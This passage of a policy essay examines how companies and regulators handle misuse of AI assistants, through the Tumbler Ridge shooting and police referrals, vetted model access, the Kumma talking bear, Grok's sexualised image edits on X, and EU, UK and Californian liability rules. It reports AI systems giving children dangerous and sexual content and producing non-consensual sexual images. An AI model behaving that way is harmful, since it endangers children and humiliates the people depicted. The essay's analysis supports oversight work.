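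Age is also a poor guide to intent. The soldier in the Las Vegas case was an adult, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker was 18. Age checks are better suited to protecting young users than protecting others from attackers.

Identity checks make bans harder to escape and may deter people who would misuse an anonymous account. But they also shut out people without suitable documents, and they attach a legal name to conversations that may cover illness, debt or a failing marriage. Requiring a check for every question would burden all users to hinder very few of them. Checks make more sense for functions that could do unusual damage.

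### Vetted access

Anthropic limits access to some of its strongest models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could use its hacking ability to secure their own software. By November it was offering the same underlying model in two forms. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2.

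This arrangement could remove many false positives without loosening restrictions for the public. In the earlier invented example, a filter wrongly refused 5,000 requests, 4,000 of them from people who study pathogens. If all of these people moved to a vetted version that answered their questions, four-fifths of the wrong refusals would disappear. The government researchers whom Claude's restrictions blocked during the hantavirus outbreak would be obvious candidates, if they had applied before it began.

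A company that vets an organisation still can't know every employee's intentions. Someone who steals an approved account also gets its weaker safeguards. Misuse by approved users should be rarer than misuse by the public, but it could be more serious because trained people are better able to act on what they learn. Approved accounts therefore need closer monitoring than ordinary ones.

Vetting also favours people with an employer who can vouch for them. A retired virologist or a student at a small college may have an equally good reason to ask but no institution to apply through. The company could assess such people individually, but it would need staff to do so and has little financial reason to spend an hour checking one subscriber.

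### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's actions in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to inform the police. They banned it, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a police referral. Some of OpenAI's safety staff had wanted to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions'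 about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who return, but it found another account only after the attacker's name became public. It then gave that account to the police. Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones who has reviewed large parts of the history of both accounts, told Vennavally-Rao that they contained long fantasies about mass killing. ChatGPT refused some of the requests and answered others.

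Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems ever flagged the later account, but OpenAI declined to answer his questions. The answer would help show what needs fixing. If the software flagged the account and reviewers let it continue, their judgement or their rules were at fault. If nothing flagged it, a lower threshold for calling the police would have made no difference to that account, because no reviewer would have read it.

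Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Police would have had about eight months to act, but the public evidence doesn't show what they would have found or been able to do.

OpenAI appears to have loosened its referral criteria after the June ban but before the shooting. Reviewers now accept that someone may be dangerous even if they haven't discussed a target, a method and a time with ChatGPT, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

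In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

The October changes go further. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, regardless of the user's age or reason for asking. This will sometimes frustrate historians and people who work to prevent school shootings, though they can still find much of the material elsewhere. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, although Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has not defined those signs.

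### When a company should tell the police

According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Solomon argued after meeting OpenAI in February that a company's own review is not enough when lives may be in danger. The best reason for a lower threshold for reporting users to police is that a company knows only what someone typed. Police may know that the same person has threatened a classmate or recently bought a gun. An ambiguous conversation could be the information they lack, and banning the account does not give it to them.

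The main objection to a looser reporting threshold is that most of the additional reports would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone. Suppose a company would report 200 users under a strict threshold, including four who would have carried out an attack, and 5,000 users under a looser one, including 10 such people. The looser threshold would find six more attackers but add 4,800 reports, or 800 for each additional attacker. At 10 hours per report, the police would spend 8,000 hours on those 800 reports, more than four years of one officer's work. Many people would accept that much work to stop a mass killing. But it would be useless unless the police could recognise the one dangerous person among the 800, and they have no proven way of doing so from a chat log. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that police lack the expertise to evaluate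 much of this material.

It can be hard to tell whether a threat is serious. In San Francisco in August 2026, Anthropic reported a user to the police over conversations that allegedly threatened its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The user had claimed to own a rifle, but told a newspaper that he was joking, and the police neither charged nor detained him, according to an Al Jazeera article reprinted in Grenada Chronicle's *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). The report wasn't necessarily a mistake, since a company can't safely assume that someone who says such things is joking. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models can't reliably distinguish hypothetical talk, such as a novelist working out a murder plot, from a real danger.

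Reporting users also raises a privacy objection, even if every report is accurate, because a company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the people worth reporting. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he sees no significant difference between that and monitoring chatbot conversations. The comparison is especially close for an assistant inside a mail program, because a filter that scans retrieved emails also scans text from people who never used the assistant. Geist (2026) warns in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a reporting duty could spread to nearly everything people write, because nearly all of it now passes through a company's servers.

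A lower threshold might also frighten away people who want help. Someone disturbed by their own violent thoughts may not describe them if a stranger could read the conversation and call the police, and then the assistant can't suggest a counsellor. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many people reacted angrily when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report threats against others. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI directed suicidal users to support services instead of informing the police. OpenAI also told BetaKit that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. These harms are plausible, but none of these sources measures how many people stay silent. Fear of a report may also deter would-be attackers, or it might only stop them from typing their plans into a chatbot.

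Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, object to relying on reports to the police at all, because a report comes only once harm is close. They would rather have a regulator make companies assess and reduce the risks in their products. They accept that OpenAI's worry about police turning up at a young person's door is not entirely unreasonable, but argue that a company should not settle the matter alone. Geist reaches a similar view, though he thinks OpenAI's approach "sounds quite reasonable" from what he has heard of it. He wants the law to make companies publish the standards they apply.

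The argument for a lower threshold for reporting seems strongest for accounts that human reviewers have already banned for violence. There are far fewer of these than accounts flagged by a filter, and reviewers have already read the conversations. A legal duty to report anything alarming would be much harder to defend, because companies would protect themselves by reporting whenever in doubt.

Canada is considering a less specific duty. Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Department of Justice Canada's legal statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect.

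### What published counts can show

OpenAI said in October that it had made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so that is roughly one referral for every 5 million users. OpenAI gave no number for any earlier quarter, so it is unclear whether the looser criteria increased referrals. It also didn't report how many of the people referred turned out to be dangerous.

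For comparison, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports about child sexual exploitation to the US clearinghouse for such cases in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The law requires those reports, and software can match uploaded images against known illegal ones. No similar collection exists for plans for violence, so companies have to rely much more on people's judgement to identify them.

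Government requests to OpenAI for user data also rose, from 309 in the second half of 2025 to 794 in the first half of 2026. The increase might reflect more crime involving ChatGPT, but it could equally come from more users or from detectives learning that they can request data. Unlike with referrals, the authorities approach the company. OpenAI (2026) says that it releases data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it disclosed data in response to one of ten emergency requests.

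Ban counts are harder to interpret than any of these. Suppose one company has 1,000 users who seriously misuse its assistant and catches 90% of them, while another has 10,000 and catches 9%. Both can report 900 bans. If a company's count doubles in a year, misuse may have doubled, detection may have improved, or the same people may have been banned repeatedly.

A published count shows that a company enforces its rules, and a detailed description of a case can teach other companies what to look for. OpenAI's threat reports describe cases in detail, but the June 2026 report doesn't give the number of accounts in the two clusters OpenAI banned, and the October post gives no totals for bans, pauses or ended chats. More useful figures would include how many appeals succeeded, how many banned users OpenAI later found on another account, and how long it took to act after the first warning sign.

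OpenAI plans to publish its first community safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, 2026) proposes requiring companies to disclose their escalation policies and report every year on official demands for user data. Even with these reports and disclosures, outsiders couldn't judge a particular decision without seeing the conversations. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for information about its policies and the attacker's exchanges with ChatGPT, and in September ordered it to hand over documents. OpenAI is challenging the order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

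### Users without a lasting account

All these measures depend on a company recognising the same person again, which it often can't do. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a banned user returned unnoticed to the company that had imposed the ban. OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from China, yet it concluded that both clusters in its June report probably originated there. A ban also covers only one company's products, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that misuse seldom stays on one platform.

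If a chatbot answers people who haven't signed in, or deletes each conversation as Meta's incognito mode does, reviewers have little or no user history to connect. Monitoring might frighten away some of these users, such as a teenager asking about abuse at home. A company can keep anonymous access for them and still limit the risk by offering fewer functions, for example by letting the chatbot answer questions but not send messages.

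Freely downloadable models don't require an account with the developer. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined information about 17,104 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and identified 11,598 that lacked proper safeguards. The researchers tested a random 84 of these and confirmed the finding for every one, so the total is unlikely to be far off. People had downloaded 25 of the 11,598 more than a million times each. Downloads don't measure misuse, because one person or an automated system can download a model repeatedly. The most popular model, with over 19 million downloads, is also a general-purpose one that its makers released without safeguards.

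Using such a model doesn't always require technical skill. Lin and colleagues also found 52 websites that offered these models as ready-made services, some with paying subscribers. Those services have accounts, but their operators have little reason to monitor or ban the customers they advertise to. Hugging Face acted against such models only when users reported them, and Lin and colleagues want hosting sites to search for them instead. Searching would make the models harder for newcomers to find, but it wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

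## Who is responsible when one company's model runs inside another's app

When an assistant runs inside a consumer app, several organisations could prevent the same harm, and each can argue that another should have done it. By contrast, no provider or app company supervises someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

### What each organisation can see and do

| | What it can observe | What it can change | What it can switch off |
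|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and answers from the apps that use its servers | Training, refusals and its own filters | An app company's access to the model |
| App company | Its users, their accounts and their complaints | Standing instructions, filters, age limits, tools and who sees the output | The assistant, one feature or one account |
| App store | The app's listing, its behaviour during review and public complaints | Age ratings and conditions for listing | Downloads and updates through that store |
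| Regulator | Its own tests, and whatever companies publish or have to hand over | Companies' conduct, through orders and fines | Access within one country, sometimes only with a court's approval |

Most of these switches are blunt. A provider that cuts off an app company because of one bad product also disables that company's good ones. An app store can remove an app but not the website that offers the same service. On 2 December 2026, the EU banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of real people into fake nudes. The next day, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge the ban, but removing apps from stores wouldn't have closed those sites.

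The model provider and the app company can leave a risk unaddressed even if both are fairly careful. Suppose a camping app and a talking toy use the same model, and a user of each asks how to light a match. The provider receives the same question from both, along with each app's standing instructions, but the toy's instructions may not mention that its users are small children. The toymaker knows who its users are, but it can't examine how the provider trained the model. It can only test the model with questions, and the provider's next update may change an answer that was safe during testing. The provider may assume that the toymaker has added a filter for children, while the toymaker assumes that the model will refuse.

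The two companies could close much of this gap by exchanging information. The provider could ask every app company whether children will use its product, apply stricter settings if they will, and tell the company about updates. The app company could pass on complaints about unsafe answers, with names removed. None of this requires the provider to reveal how its model works.

### The Kumma teddy bear

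In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of AI toys, including Kumma, a talking teddy bear sold by the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma's answers included where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. The toy also explained how to light matches and talked in detail about sex.

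News reports differ on how the sexual conversations began. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reports that researchers prompted them, but Malwarebytes' *AI teddy bear for kids responds with sexual content* (2025) reports that the bear introduced graphic ideas on its own. Both can be true if the researchers raised the subject and the bear then went further. The documented conversations were with researchers, so headlines about what the bear told children go beyond the evidence. A young child could easily ask about matches, so the bear's answers on that subject are probably the more realistic danger.

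OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, but announced no change to its model. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear and began an internal audit. According to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*, the audit would cover the model's safety training, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children.

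That list includes almost everything that could have gone wrong, so it doesn't help identify the fault. Malwarebytes notes that outsiders couldn't tell whether the bear's safeguards were missing or had failed. If FoloToy installed no filter for children, it could have added one without OpenAI's help. If it installed one that OpenAI recommended and the filter missed these answers, OpenAI would share the blame.

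The bear also used models from several companies, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Gizmodo's *AI-Powered Teddy Bear Caught Talking About Sexual Fetishes*. A tester who hears a bad answer can't tell which model wrote it, though FoloToy's records might show this. Using several models also weakens the provider's main sanction, suspension, because a toymaker that loses one supplier may be able to switch to another. FoloToy protected future buyers more reliably by halting sales than OpenAI did by suspending the company.

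PIRG's researchers pointed out that both companies acted only after PIRG published its findings. OpenAI could instead require companies that make products for children to submit test results before launch. This would delay some harmless toys, but the questions PIRG asked were not obscure, and a toymaker could have tried them in an afternoon.

### Grok's image edits on X

In the Grok case, one group of companies controls both the model's developer, xAI, and the app, the social network X, where Grok answers users' posts. Cases of people using Grok to alter photos of women to show them in bikinis or underwear began to surface in May 2025, and by late December the practice had become a craze. An analysis of 24 hours in early January 2026 estimated that Grok was making 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times as many as the five leading deepfake websites combined. In a separate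 sample of 20,000 Grok images, about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

On 9 January, X stopped Grok from posting images in reply to users who didn't pay, and showed those users a link to subscribe. This was a weak safeguard because everyone could still use X's "Edit image" button and Grok's separate app and website. It also did nothing to protect women from subscribers who altered their photos.

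On 14 January xAI announced that X users could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Later that month journalists found that verified X users and users of the separate Grok app still could. By 19 March image generation in the separate app and on the Grok website was also limited to subscribers. Reuters found that Grok made sexualised images even when users said that the person shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June 2026 people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes.

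Three countries blocked Grok in January: Indonesia for about three weeks, Malaysia for 12 days and the Philippines for about five days. Malaysia lifted its block after X added safeguards, and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove certain tools. The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the case was still open nine months later, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The blocks brought concessions much faster, but they also cut off everyone who used Grok harmlessly. The later findings suggest that the concessions didn't solve the problem.

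Ofcom discovered that some X accounts without a verified age could reach pornography under certain conditions, and X fixed this. Ofcom then dropped the part of its investigation about protecting children from such material, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content.

### How the design of X added to the harm

Grok could make sexual images in its own app too, and journalists found more graphic ones there than on X. But X made the images much easier to create and spread. The woman's photo was already on the network, so a user only had to write a short reply beneath it. Grok then posted the altered picture publicly, where her friends and colleagues might see it. Everyone who saw the exchange also learned that the tool existed and how little effort it took. The law firm CMS similarly points out, in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*, that building Grok into X gave it a much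 wider audience.

X could have reduced the harm without retraining the model. It could have shown each edited picture only to the person who asked for it, which would have stopped the automatic publication and much of the imitation. It could also have let people decide whether others may edit their photos. The first change would not replace a refusal or a filter, because users could still have made the images in private and posted them by hand. Both changes would have made the feature less convenient for ordinary users, such as friends adding a silly hat to a group photo. Only the app company could make these changes, because a provider that supplies a model to somebody else's social network doesn't decide where the pictures appear.

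### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach an app company? |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban on nudification systems | Companies that put such a system on the market, and those who use one for this purpose | Yes |
| EU transparency duties | Mainly companies that put a chatbot or image generator on the market | Yes |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Model providers | Only if it is also the model provider |
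| UK Online Safety Act | Services on which users share content, search services and publishers of pornography | Only if its app is one of these |
| UK offences for abusive image generators | Individuals and companies | Yes, if it makes or supplies such a tool |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Only if it trains one |
| California's SB 243 | Companies that offer companion chatbots | Yes |

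The EU's AI Act defines any company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name as a "provider". An app company that builds an assistant on another company's model is therefore usually a provider too, with its own duties.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the nudification ban to the Act. The ban covers systems intended to make realistic intimate or sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also covers a general image tool if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards against them. The regulation's examples include refusal training, filters, limits on use and ways to detect abuse. A company also has to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according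 to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps from spreading.

The ban would not have covered everything that people did with Grok. It applies to pictures that expose intimate parts of the body or show sexual activity, but not to partial nudity that keeps those parts covered. Many of the edits on X put women in bikinis, so they would probably fall outside the ban, although other laws on privacy or harassment might apply. The ban on use covers only people who set out to make the forbidden images, and the AI Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity. National criminal law therefore governs cases such as a teenager altering a classmate's photo at home.

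The Act's transparency rules apply to more apps but do less to prevent harm. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have needed a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies whose image or text generators were already on the market had until 2 December to start marking the output in a form that software can read, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The mark may help a platform find and remove a fake nude, but the picture is no less humiliating for the person in it.

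The Act deals with part of the information gap described earlier. Providers of general-purpose models have to give app companies documentation about what a model can and can't do, and providers of the most powerful models also have to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The 2026 regulation sets out a stronger duty when a company turns an existing system into a "high-risk" one, such as a tool for screening job applicants. Unless the original provider has clearly ruled out such uses, it will have to disclose known failures and give the company access for testing. But the high-risk rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and most email assistants and chatbots don't count as high-risk. This duty may be most useful for those products, because so many small companies build them.

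Supervision also depends on who makes the model and the product. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises an assistant if the same group of companies makes both, as Google does with Gemini in Gmail. The Commission also supervises assistants built into very large platforms and search engines. But if a small Irish company builds a homework app on an American model, an Irish authority will normally supervise the app while the Commission supervises the model. Each authority will then see only part of any misuse, as each company does, unless the two authorities share what they find.

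The UK's Online Safety Act predates the spread of built-in assistants and covers them unevenly. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, a picture made in a private conversation is generally outside the rules unless it is pornographic or users can share it with each other on the service.

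Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's images but not xAI over illegal images made in the separate Grok app, even though the same model could produce the same picture in both places. The difference is that X lets users share images with one another. X therefore has to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it and remove it quickly. If it has failed, Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

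The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, reaches companies that the Online Safety Act misses. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, it requires the removal of intimate images within 48 hours and creates offences for tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* also lists an offence of making available chatbots that generate certain prohibited content, but Osborne Clarke's summary doesn't mention it. The House of Lords had voted for such an offence in March, but the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*.

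The new Act lets ministers make that extension through regulations. On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to do it. *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) reports that the proposals cover one-to-one chatbots, image and video generators, and coding tools. Until new regulations take effect, an app company can still stay outside much of the Online Safety Act by keeping its assistant's conversations private. Private conversations prevent public humiliation of the kind that happened on X, but they don't protect a child who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot.

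California passed two laws in 2025 that divide responsibility in nearly opposite ways. SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than a set amount of computing power. All of them must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons that could kill many people. A company that only builds an app on one of these models has no duties under SB 53.

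SB 243 applies to whoever offers a companion chatbot to the public, even if another company made the model. The operator needs a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide or self-harm. If it knows a user is a minor, it has to remind them regularly that they are talking to AI and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law excludes chatbots used only for work such as customer service, so an assistant that summarises email would probably fall outside it. A teddy bear that builds a relationship with its owner might well be covered, and then FoloToy, rather than OpenAI, would have had these duties.

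### Where liability should fall

Holding the model provider liable makes most sense for faults that appear in every app. Suppose 2,000 apps use a model that sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. The provider could fix the fault once for $500,000. Adding a filter to each app instead would cost $2,000 per app, or $4 million in total, and some app companies wouldn't do it.

The calculation changes if the answer is dangerous only in some apps. If 20 of the 2,000 make products for small children, filtering advice about matches out of those 20 would cost $40,000, and the camping apps could still give it. A provider that was liable for every misuse would have good reason to make the model refuse everywhere. It might also stop publishing models for others to download, because it can't correct the copies. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) also argues that companies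 with appropriate safeguards, whose systems don't openly facilitate sexual deepfakes, should not be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak them.

The EU accepted part of this argument. It considers whether the safeguards were reasonable for the particular system and the way the company distributes it. But it also expects companies to prepare for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards, so a jailbreak is not a complete defence. This seems a better rule than full immunity, because a company that knows about a common bypass can choose to close it.

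The app company chooses the audience and features and earns money from the product. FoloToy decided to sell a chatbot to children, and X decided to have Grok publish the pictures it generated. But a small app company can't inspect the model it depends on and may go bankrupt before it can compensate anyone. A provider could also use its contract to shift all the risk to small app companies. These are good reasons to make providers share information and pay for faults they concealed, but they don't excuse an app company that never tested its product with obvious questions before launch.

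The user who deliberately makes an abusive image is the person most to blame. In the UK, creating an intimate image of someone without their consent, or asking for one, has been a crime since 6 February 2026. X similarly announced in January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

But punishing users can't deal with misuse on the scale that X allowed. At 6,700 images an hour, Grok would have made about 160,000 a day. If only 1% of them broke the law, that would be 1,600 criminal cases a day, and many of the users would have been anonymous or abroad. A company could have stopped most of those images with a single change. Holding users liable also makes no sense when the user is the person at risk, as when a child uses a talking bear.

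People harmed by Grok's images have mostly brought claims against xAI. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued the company over sexual images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. They want damages and a court order to stop Grok from producing such images, and only xAI could comply with that order.

When the model and the app belong to different companies, victims will often be unable to tell which one was at fault, as with the bear that used several models. It would be fairer to let them claim compensation from the app company, whose name is on the product, and let that company recover the money from the model provider if the model was at fault. The app company would then have a strong reason to keep proper records and to choose a provider that discloses known faults and can afford to pay.
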